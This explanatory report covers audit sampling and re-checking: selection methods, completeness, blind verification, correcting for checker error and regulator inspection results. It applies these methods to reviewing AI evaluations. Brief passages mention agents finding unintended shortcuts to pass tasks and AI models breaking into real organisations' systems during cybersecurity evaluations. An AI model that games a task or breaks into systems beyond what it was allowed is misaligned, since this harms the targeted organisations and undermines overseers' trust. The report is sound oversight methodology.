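The FRC found no significant deficiencies in the seven firms' methods. Six based their control samples on statistical models, mainly the AICPA's, and the seventh did not. Some firms initially struggled to explain how they had derived their methods, in some cases because they had adopted the original models decades earlier. The audit files were a bigger problem, because in the working papers the FRC examined from eight inspections, teams gave little or no explanation of the judgments behind their sample sizes. Some had overestimated the assurance that other tests provided, and had then checked too few items to reach a conclusion.

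The formula gives the chance of a clean sample if the control is bad. The chance that the control is bad after a clean sample also depends on how common bad controls were beforehand, so a clean sample deserves more suspicion at a company where most controls are broken. The formula therefore doesn't quite support how auditors interpret 95% confidence, which the FRC describes as a 95% probability that the balance they are testing contains no material misstatement.

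Firms also differ in what they do after finding a failure. Two of the experts whom Christensen and colleagues surveyed said that a team can double the sample and accept the control if it finds no more failures. Suppose a team tests 25 cases, finds one failure and tests 25 more. For a control that fails 11.3% of the time, allowing this second test raises the probability of wrongly accepting the control from 5% to about 5.8%. The increase stays this small only if the team doesn't keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable. Another expert's firm typically doesn't expand the sample, because it expects to find more failures.

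### Choosing the cases

The formulas apply only if chance decides which cases the reviewer checks. In simple random selection, the reviewer numbers the leavers from 1 to 300 and has a computer pick 54 different numbers at random. Every leaver has the same chance of selection, and so does every combination of 54.

Systematic selection, such as taking every 40th invoice from a random starting point, usually works about as well as random selection. It fails if the list has a pattern that matches the interval. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* gives the example of a construction payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. Taking every tenth name selects either only crew leaders or no crew leaders.

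In stratified selection, the reviewer divides the population into groups and samples each one at random. Suppose 40 of the 300 leavers had administrator rights, so a late closure could do more damage. A simple random sample of 54 would include only about seven administrators. The reviewer could instead pick 20 of the 40 administrators and 40 of the other 260 leavers. If three administrators and one other leaver had late closures, the unweighted rate would be four in 60, or 6.7%. That figure is too high for the company as a whole because the reviewer sampled a larger share of the administrators. Weighting each group by its size gives 15% of 40 plus 2.5% of 260, or an estimated 12.5 late closures, which is 4.2% of the 300.

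IAASA lets auditors project a group's results only to that group, so clean results for 20 administrators would not show that the company closed the other 260 leavers' accounts on time.

Stratifying also requires extra screening when the important group is rare and the list doesn't identify its members. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking the reliability of data-release methods, calculates that finding 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the population may mean screening about 25,000. It also warns that a large random sample of the whole population can be uninformative about such a group. For AI transcripts, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling rare but critical categories at a higher rate, such as conversations about mental health crises that make up 5% of the total.

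Risk-targeted selection picks the cases most likely to be wrong. For AI agents, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests checking runs that ended in tool errors, runs that came close to a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. This is often the fastest way to find problems. But if a reviewer picks the 25 most suspicious cases and eight fail, the 32% failure rate describes only those 25. If all 25 pass, the reviewer learns that the suspicious signs were misleading but still doesn't know the failure rate for the other cases.

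A reviewer can favour risky cases and still estimate the overall rate of defects, if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. The reviewer then gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be picked, so a case with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that simple random sampling gives unbiased estimates, but that they vary a lot from sample to sample when defects are rare. Ideally, the reviewer would concentrate on the defective cases, but nobody can identify those before checking them. The reviewer therefore has to guess where the defects are, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample.

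Haphazard selection means picking cases without a system while trying to avoid bias, for example by scrolling through a spreadsheet and stopping here and there. People tend to skip awkward files and the first and last rows, so the selection isn't truly random. Nobody can calculate the chance that a particular case would be picked, so the formulas don't apply. Auditing standards still permit haphazard selection when auditors make no statistical claim from the sample. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed it in control tests, and only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate.

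The FRC saw less reason for haphazard selection now that companies can export their records to a spreadsheet. In several audits, the team's sample calculator showed "Random" when the team had picked the items haphazardly. All seven firms agreed to consider stating in their guidance that random selection is preferred.

Block selection, such as taking every payment made on three particular days, is weaker still. The AICPA's guide counts this as a sample of three days out of about 250, however many payments the auditor checks, because payments made on the same day tend to be handled correctly or incorrectly together.

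Reviewers can generalize to the whole population from random, systematic or stratified samples, and from risk-targeted samples if they know each control's chance of selection. Haphazard samples, block samples and cases picked purely on suspicion can reveal failures, but reviewers can't use them to estimate how common failures are. Many reviewers would do well to draw a random sample first, then add a few suspicious cases and report the two sets of results separately.

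### Is the list complete?

A random sample represents only the list it came from. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* gives the example of an auditor who samples payment vouchers from a filing cabinet. If someone has removed vouchers from the cabinet, the auditor's conclusion covers only the ones that are left. Similarly, an auditor checking whether a company billed for everything it shipped has to sample the shipping records rather than the bills, because an unbilled shipment has no bill.

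The list of leavers has the same weakness if the IT department compiled it from its own closure tickets. If nobody told IT that an employee had left, that person would have no ticket, would be missing from the list and would probably still have an open account. A reviewer can first check the list against headcount. Suppose the company had 2,100 employees on January 1, hired 250 during the year and had 2,040 on December 31. Then 310 people must have left, and the list of 300 is ten short. Even if the reviewer checked all 300 and found no failures, the accounts of the other ten could still be open.

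The totals can also agree by accident, for example if ten duplicates offset ten omissions. A second check starts from a source that the people running the control don't maintain. The reviewer could take 59 random names from payroll's record of final salary payments and look for each on the list. If all 59 are there, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the list omits less than 5% of the people in the payroll record. IAASA requires auditors to obtain evidence of completeness whenever they sample, but does not prescribe a method.

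For AI tests, the hosting company's invoices or usage records can serve the same purpose as the payroll. If a developer reports one run of 200 requests and the usage records show 1,000 test requests that week, the reviewer should ask about the other 800. Even a very large review can miss problems if its list is incomplete. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that its search of earlier cybersecurity tests had left out a set of transcripts that contained another incident.

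The reviewer also needs to know whether the control changed during the year. Suppose the company automated its account closures on July 1. A sample of 54 from the whole year can show how the company performed overall, but only about 27 cases will come from the new system. If those 27 show no failures, the reviewer can rule out only failure rates of about 10% or more. A reader who wants to rely on the automated control needs a separate, larger sample from the second half of the year.

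### Who picks the sample

If the staff who ran the control choose the 25 cases, a clean result is almost no evidence that the control worked. Even if 100 of the 300 cases were closed late, the staff could still hand over 25 that were closed on time. This can happen without dishonesty, because they may choose the files that are easiest to find, and those are likely to be the ones where everything went smoothly.

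Staff who can foresee the sample have a similar advantage. If the reviewer always tests December, they can be careful in December. If they learn a week in advance which cases the reviewer will test, they can correct or invent the missing records. Suppose 15 of the 300 closures were late. A random sample of 54 would contain about three of them, so staff who know the sample could pass by altering about three records, while staff who don't would have to alter all 15 to be sure of passing.

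The staff should first hand over the full list, and the reviewer should store a copy that nobody can change before generating the random numbers. The reviewer should ask for the evidence soon after announcing the selection. If the reviewer also saves the random-number generator's starting value and the software version, a later reviewer can reproduce the selection and confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient case.

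Staff can safely know how the selection works, provided they can't predict its outcome. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a scheme of this kind for AI companies, in which independent auditors would choose pieces of research, some at random, and question the responsible staff to see whether they understand work that AI largely produced. The researchers calculate that if staff would fail on 25% of the pieces, 17 audits per quarter would give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. This applies the zero-failure rule with p at 25% and a stricter confidence level. But if staff would fail on only 2% of the pieces, the company would pass all 17 audits about 71% of the time.

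### Several rounds

Repeating a small sample makes the reviewer more likely to catch a lasting defect. If the defect affects a constant share p of cases, the chance that k rounds of n random cases all miss it is (1 − p)^(nk). With 25 cases each quarter and a failure rate of 5%, the first round misses the defect 28% of the time, the first two both miss it 7.7% of the time, and all four miss it 0.6% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, all four rounds miss it about 37% of the time.

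This calculation understates the chance of missing a short-lived defect. Suppose an approval control runs 1,000 times a week, or 13,000 times a quarter, and a software fault makes it fail completely for one week. In that quarter, 7.7% of the approvals are bad. The formula for a lasting defect, applied to four quarterly rounds of 25 cases, gives about a 0.03% chance of missing the fault. But only the 25 cases from the affected quarter could reveal it, and the chance that they all miss the bad week is 13.5%. If each round covers only the last week of its quarter, the fault will be missed unless it happened in that week.

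Spreading the sample over time helps catch a fault confined to one week. A random sample of 52 approvals from the whole year misses the bad week about 36% of the time. Taking one random approval from each week uses the same number of cases and always catches the fault if every approval in the bad week failed. If only half of them failed, the chance of catching it drops to 50%. The PCAOB recommends a selection method that can draw from the entire period, and stratifying by week also ensures that every week is sampled.

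When the reviewer finds a failure, its date may be more useful than the overall failure rate. IAASA suggests that if several failures share a feature, such as a location or period, the auditor may identify every case with that feature and extend the tests to them. A reviewer who finds one bad approval from the second week of May should look at more approvals from that week before calculating a failure rate for the year.

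### When failures are too rare to sample

The methods above work when the reader can accept a small share of failures, but they work badly when even a handful is too many. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

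A random sample of 60 runs, the size in the PCAOB's example, would have included at least one of the six about 0.26% of the time. A sample of 299, enough to exclude a failure rate of 1%, would have done so about 1.3% of the time. A 95% chance of finding even one would require about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total, calculated with the exact formula. At that size, a reviewer might as well check every run. A reviewer who found no failures in 60 runs could still have correctly stated that fewer than 5% of runs went wrong, but that would be little help to anyone asking whether a model had attacked a real company.

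The PCAOB requires auditors to examine all the data, rather than a sample, unless the cost of doing so justifies accepting some uncertainty. Examining everything is often practical for rare and serious failures, because software can search every record for signs of trouble and people can read the ones it flags. A script can compare the leaving and closing times of all 300 leavers in seconds, so the reviewer can concentrate on retracing a sample of those times to their sources.

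Sampling is still useful here for testing the search. Lawyers have long used software to find relevant documents in large collections, and they sample the documents the software rejects in what they call an elusion test. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which the sample shows with 95% confidence that between 0.06% and 0.81% of the rejected documents are relevant, or 60 to 810 documents. If the search found 4,000 relevant documents, it found between 83% and 99% of the total.

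ACEDS warns that testing only the rejected documents can overestimate the share of relevant documents that the search found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. If only 3,000 of the 4,000 documents marked relevant really are, and the search missed 400, it found 88% of the relevant documents, not the 91% calculated from the original count.

For AI transcripts, this means checking both the flagged and the unflagged ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) checked both for a scanner that looks for flaws in tests of AI agents. The researchers aimed for human review of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. Even with so many flagged cases, they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner catches were imprecise.

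In a very large collection, a sample of the rejected items can contain no missed cases even when there are many. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a closer look. If a reviewer checked 3,000 of the remaining 472 million at random and found nothing wrong, that would rule out a miss rate above 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 470,000 missed transcripts.

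A better test of such a search is whether it finds cases that the reviewer already knows about, or has planted without telling the people running it. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents known by then. But by the zero-failure rule, finding four out of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses just over half of all incidents. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find. For a stronger result, a developer would need to plant dozens of varied examples. Finding 59 out of 59 would show that the search catches more than 95% of incidents like the planted ones.

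## How is a sampled case re-checked, and what does the result prove?

After the reviewer draws the sample, someone must try to reproduce each case's recorded result from the evidence. Two people with the same file can reach different answers if they apply different rules, or if one already knows the result in the register. The order of the steps guards against both problems.

### The procedure

The reviewer begins by writing down what will count as a failure. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an older UK edition of the international sampling standard, tells auditors to define failure so that they count all the relevant conditions and no others. In its example, a customer pays a bill just before the date of an audit check, and the company receives the payment just after it. The two sets of books differ on that date, but nobody has made an error. For account closures, the reviewer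 has to decide whether the 24 hours run from the end of the last shift or from the time on the resignation form, and whether one forgotten account makes the whole case late.

The reviewer should also set the tolerances before seeing the results, so that they can't be chosen to suit the outcome. If the register rounds to the nearest hour, a difference of 30 minutes between the recorded time and the derived one might be acceptable. The 24-hour limit itself should have no such margin. If the register shows "24 hours, on time" and the logs show 24 hours and 20 minutes, the figures agree within the tolerance, but the case was late according to the logs. A sensible rule is to count a case as a match only if the figure is within the tolerance and the verdict, on time or late, is the same.

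The reviewer next gets the original records from the system that created them, rather than from the person who runs the control. Here, those records are the system's own log and the personnel file, not a spreadsheet that the IT manager has prepared. The PCAOB treats original documents as more reliable than scans or other converted copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. If the company produces the data, the auditor has to test that it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that some audit teams mistook this check for a test of the amounts in the accounts. In practice, the reviewer can watch the administrator run the query and keep a copy of the query with the output.

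Someone other than the re-checker then removes the recorded result from the file. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. According to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), a panel that reviewed the error found that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the two later examinations. The panel recommended blind verification, where the verifier does not know the earlier conclusion. Slides on the NIST website describe an FBI policy that also hides the first examiner's identity and the details of the case from the verifier.

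Auditors are open to the same influence. *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (2018) compared auditors whose forms contained last year's risk ratings with auditors who started from blank forms. Those with filled-in forms were less accurate about risks that had changed, because they were more likely to keep the old rating and to work fast. The experiment concerned risk ratings rather than re-checks, but a re-checker who can see "18 hours, on time" is similarly tempted to stop once the evidence looks roughly right.

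The re-checker derives the result and writes it down with the working before comparing it with the register. If the two results differ, a second person works through the case without knowing which answer came from whom. The second person should also get some cases where the results matched. Otherwise they know that every case is disputed, and they can correct false alarms but never find a failure that the first re-checker missed.

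Finally, the reviewer records the outcome, the reason for it and both people's answers. Keeping the overruled answers helps show how often the re-checkers make mistakes.

### Four outcomes

A case is reproduced if the reviewer reaches the recorded result within the tolerance. The evidence is missing if a record isn't where it should be when the reviewer looks for it. The result is different if the records exist but lead to another answer. The re-check could not be attempted if the reviewer never got to examine the evidence, for example because a contractor refused access to its system. Every outcome except "reproduced" is a mismatch.

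Dropping the cases that reviewers could not attempt can hide failures. Suppose five of 25 sampled leavers worked at a branch office that never answers the reviewer's emails, and the other 20 cases are fine. Without the five, the report would read "20 checked, no failures", although the sample could contain anywhere from zero to five failures, or up to 20%. The remaining 20 cases also no longer represent the whole company, because they come only from the offices that cooperated. An office that closed accounts late has the most reason not to reply, and dropping its cases would let it avoid a recorded failure that way. Replacing the five with leavers from other offices has the same effect and is harder to notice.

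The international rule that counts lost records as deviations also applies to these cases. The PCAOB gives auditors slightly more discretion: they should consider why they could not test the item and "ordinarily" count it as a deviation.

If a reviewer runs out of time to check a case, they should go back and finish the check. If this is impossible, the case stays in the count under its own label, so that a reader can tell an unchecked case from a late one.

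### Twenty-five account closures

Suppose a reviewer selects 25 of the company's 300 leavers at random. The tolerable failure rate is 10%, and the reviewer plans to accept the control only if no case fails. One person selected had withdrawn her resignation, so the check does not apply to her and the reviewer properly replaces her with the next randomly selected leaver. Every case except number 18 is marked "on time" in the register.

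| Case | Time in the register | What the original records show | Outcome | Closed within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | 2 to 22 hours | Within 30 minutes of the register each time | Reproduced | Yes |
| 18 | 31 hours | 31 hours | Reproduced | No |
| 19 | 20 hours | 25 hours at first; 20 after a second person corrected the time zone | Reproduced | Yes |
| 20 | 6 hours | 78 hours, because the HR system had the wrong leaving date | Different result | No |
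| 21 | 4 hours | 4 hours for email, 52 for payroll | Different result | No |
| 22 and 23 | 18 and 11 hours | 15 and 8 hours; the register shows when someone filled in the form | Different result | Yes |
| 24 | 9 hours | The log for that week no longer exists | Evidence missing | Unknown |
| 25 | 12 hours | The contractor that runs the door system did not release its log | Could not be attempted | Unknown |

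The re-check reproduced 19 of the 25 results, so six register entries, or 24%, are mismatches. This rate measures the register's accuracy, which is separate from whether the accounts closed on time. Case 18 closed late and was correctly recorded as late, while cases 22 and 23 closed on time but had the wrong figures recorded. Three closures (18, 20 and 21) were certainly late, which is 12% of the sample. Counting the two unknown cases as deviations brings the total to five, or 20%. The plan allowed no deviations, so the reviewer can't rely on this control for the year with either three deviations or five.

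The company may ask the reviewer to test more cases. The FRC text lists a larger sample as one possible response, along with testing a different control, changing the auditor's other tests or asking management to investigate. But the failures already found still count. If the reviewer checks another 25 cases, finds nothing wrong and does not count the two unknowns as failures, the result is three late closures in 50. If 30 of the 300 closures were late, exactly the tolerable rate, a sample of 50 would still contain three or fewer late closures about 23% of the time.

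The company may also ask the reviewer to set a failure aside as an anomaly, one that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the rest of the population. The IT manager might explain that the payroll account in case 21 stayed open because the only payroll administrator was ill. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which uses the international text, allows this only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must also have done extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the problem does not affect the remaining cases. The manager's explanation doesn't show that the cause was unique to case 21. The reviewer would have to check everyone who left during the illness and find out what happened when the administrator was on holiday. Case 20 is even less likely to qualify, because the HR system supplies the leaving date for all 300 people.

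*Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000), a review of earlier studies, found that auditors frequently set an error aside when they believe it is unique. A 1986 study concluded that this practice is generally inappropriate, but two studies from the 1990s found that auditors use it judiciously and that it sometimes has good theoretical and practical grounds.

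### When the re-checker is wrong

The conclusion about the 25 closures assumes that the final verdict on each case is right. Suppose instead that a re-checker catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 4% of sound cases. If t is the true failure rate, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate, the mismatch rate m should be:

m = c × t + f × (1 − t)

The first part is the real failures that the re-checker caught and the second is the false alarms. Solving for t gives:

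t = (m − f) / (c − f)

With a mismatch rate of 10%, the estimated true rate is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 7%. In a sample of 500 cases, that would mean about 35 real failures and 465 sound cases. The 50 mismatches would include about 31 of the real failures and 19 false alarms, so more than a third would be the re-checker's own errors. For this re-checker, the raw mismatch rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below about 29% and understates it above that.

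The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to large language models that grade other models' answers, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. A reviewer can measure those rates by mixing in cases whose answers are already known. If the 90% comes from 50 known failures and the 4% from 100 known sound cases, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 12% for the true rate.

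Doubling the main sample to 1,000 would barely narrow the interval, since the lower end would rise only to 0.8%. Testing the re-checker on 500 known sound cases instead of 100 would narrow it to between 3.5% and 11%. When failures are rare, nearly all cases are sound, so a small error in the estimated false-flag rate has a large effect on the result. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of known case is most worth adding.

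Catch rates can be far below 90%. Caster and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted errors in customers' balances, then wrote to the customers to confirm the amounts. In one experiment, the letters exposed only 47% of the errors. Customers were more likely to report a balance that was too high than one that was too low, so a single catch rate can hide large differences between types of failure. If the re-checker in the example caught 47% of failures instead of 90%, the same 10% mismatch rate would imply a true failure rate of about 14%.

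Reviewers don't always have cases with known answers. Bonett and Clute (1990), in *Audit sampling with nonsampling errors of the first type*, showed that missed errors bias the usual estimates downward, and proposed a double-audit plan to correct this. In a simple version of the idea, two people check the same cases independently. If one finds eight failures, the other finds six, and four failures are on both lists, then the second person caught half of the first person's failures. This suggests that the second person's six failures are about half of the total, which would be about 12, although the two people together found only ten. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to miss the same difficult cases.

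The correction can also fail. If the mismatch rate is lower than the false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set negative estimates to zero. It also assumed that the classifier's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs, just as a reviewer has to assume that the test cases were about as hard as the real ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the checker is barely better than chance. For example, with a catch rate of 50% and a false-flag rate of 40%, a change of one percentage point in the mismatch rate moves the estimate by ten points.

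A checker that reports nothing is even worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI grader that missed most kinds of defect in conversations with AI agents and flagged nothing in one batch, so no correction could recover that batch's true rate. The paper estimates that if such a grader reported defects in 10% of cases, the real figure might be 29% to 56%, though it presents this only as an order of magnitude. Even when the correction formula works, the result may be too imprecise to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

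The formula also assumes that every case ends in a verdict. Error rates measured on complete files don't account for lost logs or locked systems. The reviewer should apply the correction only to the cases that someone could check, and report the others alongside the corrected result.

### Reproducible and correct

A recorded result is reproducible if an independent person can reach it again from the evidence, and correct if it is true. The mismatches among the 25 closures had several causes. In cases 20 and 21, the control failed. In cases 22 and 23, the control worked but the bookkeeping was faulty. In case 24, a record was lost. Case 19 would have been recorded as a failure because of a poor re-check if nobody had looked again.

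To separate these causes, a reviewer can have someone else repeat the derivation and look for another record of the same event. If the closure log is gone, for example, the email server may still show when the account stopped working. Even a real control failure may not have caused harm. The PCAOB's example is a payment with no evidence of approval, which may still have been authorised and proper. The PCAOB expects errors in the accounts to be rarer than failures of the controls meant to prevent them.

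Matches need as much care. If the re-checker in case 20 had taken the leaving date from the HR system, as the register did, the answer would have been six hours and the case would have matched. A larger sample does not protect against this, but some auditors think it does. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* gave 81 senior auditors from the four largest firms a case about a company that estimated its revenue from long-term contracts. Gaps in the company's process made overstatement likely, and the planned audit test reviewed that same process. A third of the auditors judged that a larger sample would deal with the problem.

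The same thing can happen when a reviewer rescores an AI test with the developer's scoring rule. If the rule counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even one that goes on to give dangerous instructions, every re-check will return the same 194 refusals out of 200.

A match can also confirm that people correctly followed a poor control. Suppose the company's closure list covers email, payroll and door cards but omits a shared password for the customer database. Even if all 300 closures were on time and every re-check matched, every leaver could still read the customers' records from home.

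### Does auditing reward what is easy to check?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. The quality of teaching or medical care is hard for an outsider to observe, so auditors examined each organisation's control systems and the records they produced. Organisations responded by making themselves auditable. Some had a compliance office keep the files in order while the work went on as before, and others changed the work to suit the measures. Power argued that in both cases a clean audit could reassure people without much evidence that the service had improved.

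Account closures fit his description well. Anyone can check whether an account was closed within a 24-hour limit by comparing timestamps. But there is almost nothing to sample when checking whether a manager noticed that a departing engineer was copying customer data. The PCAOB says that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence, so a programme built on sampled records will tend to leave them untested.

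There is good evidence that financial audits lead to corrections that matter. Caster and colleagues cite an analysis of nine studies, covering more than 1,500 audits, in which correcting the errors auditors found reduced reported earnings and assets by an average of two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as material. Accounting rules define the right answer fairly closely, so this evidence applies much less to hospitals or AI safety, where people disagree about what to measure.

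Defenders can also point to the effect on auditors. The same review describes a study of 232 quality reviews of school-district audits in Texas. The study found that audit quality was higher when auditors knew that someone would review their work. Power could answer that a review of audit files may reward better files as well as better audits.

The most persuasive reply is that without checkable records, a reviewer usually has to take the word of whoever ran the control. When Virginia's auditor compared leaving dates with personnel files, the errors were in the records, but accounts had actually stayed open. Power's criticism is a reason to add other tests rather than to stop re-checking. For example, a reviewer could search every system for logins by people who had already left. This tests for the harm the control is supposed to prevent, and it can find the shared database password that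 the closure list left out.

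## How often does completed audit work fail a second look?

US regulators have re-checked auditors' finished work on a large scale. The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies every year, and federal bodies have reviewed random samples of audits of grant recipients and employee benefit plans. In each programme's latest results, the share of seriously deficient audits was 8% for the four largest firms' listed clients, about 36% for grant recipients and 30% for benefit plans. In most failing cases, the reviewers concluded that the auditor's file did not support the opinion, but they rarely showed that the opinion was wrong.

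### Listed companies

In August 2026, the PCAOB released its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest US audit firms. An audit fails (a "Part I.A" finding) if the PCAOB judges that the firm issued its opinion without sufficient evidence. The opinion may cover the company's accounts, its controls over financial reporting or both. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one failing audit in which the team tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to calculate some of the company's revenue, and one of its revenue samples was too small.

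The counts below come from that report and four others in the series: *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026).

| Firm | Failing audits, 2023 inspections | Failing audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 22 of 59 | 3 of 64 |
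| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 10 of 57 | 6 of 64 |
| These four (the "Big Four") together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

Inspectors found problems in 20% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2024, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Issues Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), a law firm's summary of a PCAOB staff paper. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports a 2025 rate of 33% for Grant Thornton. Many smaller firms do worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39% of all audits they examined in 2024, and in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms.

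The PCAOB warns that its selection is not a representative sample. At each Big Four firm in 2025, inspectors picked 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked four more. Inspectors reviewed only part of each audit, usually the more difficult areas. Nineteen of the 20 failures were among the 192 audits picked for risk, a rate of 9.9%, and one was among the other 64. At most one of the 48 random picks across the four firms therefore failed, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

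The failure rate also fell among Big Four audits that inspectors had not picked for risk, from 12 of 59 (20%) in 2023 to one of 64 in 2025. Inspectors choosing less risky files can't explain this drop.

The fall could reflect better audits or more lenient inspectors. CFO Dive reports that EY attributes its improvement to several years of investment in technology, among other changes. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall in the Big Four's rate from 2024 to 2025 at one in 14,000. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge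 draft findings in private, so a published report may leave out problems that inspectors raised.

Kramer accepts that any answer is speculative, because the law keeps the process confidential. The PCAOB could test for leniency by having experienced inspectors regrade some files from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the original results. A failure rate for the 2025 files far above the published 8% would suggest that the original inspections were lenient.

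### Federal grant recipients

State governments, local governments and charities must have a "single audit" each year if their spending of federal grant money reaches a threshold, which was $500,000 a year at the time of the study. The audit covers both their accounts and their use of the grants. In 2002, a White House budget official told Congress that agencies had found serious problems in these audits. But the agencies had not checked a statistical sample, so nobody knew how common the problems were.

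Federal inspectors general and three state auditors drew a random sample of 208 audits from the 38,523 accepted between April 2003 and March 2004 to measure how often completed audit work fails a second look. They published the results in the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency's *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007). They sampled audits covering at least $50 million of federal money much more heavily than the rest, then weighted the results.

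| Result | Large audits (96 of 852) | Other audits (112 of 37,671) | All audits, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The margins of error are 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points at 90% confidence. "Limited reliability" means the auditor must correct significant deficiencies before anyone can rely on the whole audit. "Unacceptable" means either that readers can't rely on the opinion about at least one major grant programme or that the report contains a material error.

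The reviewers also looked at how auditors had tested transactions in 50 of the audits. The number tested varied with no consistent pattern, and many files did not record how many transactions the auditors had to choose from.

Testifying for the state accountancy boards, Costello (2007), in *David Costello Statement*, called it encouraging that acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money. But that percentage applies only to the sample, where large audits covered over 99% of the money. In the full population they covered about five-sixths, and reweighting to match lowers the figure to roughly 87%. That is still high, and a share of money is the right kind of figure for a government that wants to know how much of its spending was soundly audited. For someone relying on the audit of one small charity, the 48.2% is more relevant.

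### Employee benefit plans

The U.S. Department of Labor oversees US pension, health and other employee benefit plans, most of which need an annual audit if they have more than 100 participants. For its *Audit Quality Study* (2023), department staff reviewed the files from a random sample of 307 of the 86,863 audits for plan years beginning in 2020. An audit failed if at least one area of the work had a major deficiency under professional standards. The estimated failure rate was 30%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 35%).

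Earlier rounds found rates of 23% in 1989, 19% in 1997, 33% in 2004 and 39% in 2015. The drop from 39% to 30% is statistically significant, but most of it seems to have come from a change in who does the audits. The 2015 study looked at audits for 2011, so the table compares 2011 with 2020.

| Plan audits the firm does each year | Failure rate, 2011 | Failure rate, 2020 | Share of all audits, 2011 | Share of all audits, 2020 |
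|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 75.8% | 70.0% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 to 5 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 6 to 24 | 67.4% | 50.1% | 22% | 16% |
| 25 to 99 | 41.5% | 38.0% | 23% | 23% |
| 100 or more | 12.0% | 17.0% | 42% | 55% |

If each group of firms had kept its 2011 failure rate and only their shares of the audits had changed, the overall rate would still have fallen from 39% to about 31%, because so much of the work moved to firms that do many of these audits. Only the group with six to 24 audits improved by a statistically significant amount.

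The AICPA, quoted by NASBA (2024), responded that the study confirmed an old pattern in which firms that do the fewest plan audits have the highest deficiency rates. The table supports this, although the 70% figure comes from only 20 audits. But the largest practices audit far bigger plans. They audited 62% of the $928 billion held by plans with deficient audits, so removing occasional auditors would leave most of that money with the same auditors.

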